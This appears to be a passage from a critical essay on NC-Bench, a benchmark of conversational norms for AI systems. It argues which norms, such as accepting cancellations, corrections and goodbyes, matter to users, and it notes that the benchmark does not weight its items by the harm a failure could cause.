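Users depend on a system's ability to stay silent much more in speech, where an unwanted reply can drown out somebody else. Emma's "okay" was meant to keep ChatGPT reading, and Tom's last goodbye to Pepper should have ended the exchange. Both users needed a machine that could sometimes say nothing. A model may pass NC-Bench with a blank reply and still be used in a product that never lets it stay silent.

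### Questions the document cannot answer

Moore and colleagues list refusing among the actions that conversation science defines. CA recognises "I don't know" as a response to a question, usually given with a reason, but it does not specify which sources a speaker should rely on. A well-read friend asked about Gorbachev's military policy will answer from memory, and would be odd to refuse because one particular article does not cover it.

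The model in NC-Bench must refuse to answer from general knowledge because its system instruction requires it to. Without that instruction, such an answer would be a good reply if it were correct. The rule may still be among the benchmark's most important for users, since someone consulting a company's documents may act on an invented answer. But its authority comes from the need for accuracy and the developer's choice of sources.

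### "Is there anything else?"

NC-Bench also accepts replies that ask whether the user wants anything else. Bank clerks ask this because their job is to help customers, who often have several errands. Between friends, it would be a strange reply to "Got it" after a remark about Wittgenstein. The question belongs to service work, so it makes sense from a bank's chatbot but is poor evidence of general conversational ability.

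Users of Frohlich and Luff's welfare adviser had to turn down at least one chance to continue before the program would exchange goodbyes, though they could shorten the process with a button marked "I HAVE TO GO". The designers took this procedure from Schegloff and Sacks's account of closings. It protects two people from misunderstanding each other, but someone who has finished with a benefits program does not owe it an explanation for leaving, so the procedure became an obstacle.

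### Which norms bind

The remaining patterns can also be judged by what the user loses when the machine departs from them. A customer who says "never mind" may end up with an unwanted booking or bill if the machine doesn't stop the request. One who says "No, I mean my savings account" needs the next answer to be about savings. Someone who asks what "term insurance" means cannot choose a policy until they know. These norms apply whether users think of the machine as a person or as a voice-operated form, because any usable interface needs a way to cancel, correct and get help. The machine should also ask for a missing detail when a wrong guess would have serious consequences, and accept a goodbye, since users need to be able to leave.

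Other patterns mainly imitate people, and users lose little without them. An "um" before a request, a word-for-word repeat of text that is still on the screen, and a long goodbye all come from situations unlike typed chat. A designer may still want some of them for charm or because a particular group of users likes them, but leaving them out is not a failure.

NC-Bench does not weight its items by how much a failure could harm the user. Its complex request set has 40 items in which the user asks for a repeat and 20 in which the user abandons a request, so a model can earn twice as many points for repeating a sentence as for dropping an order the customer has cancelled.
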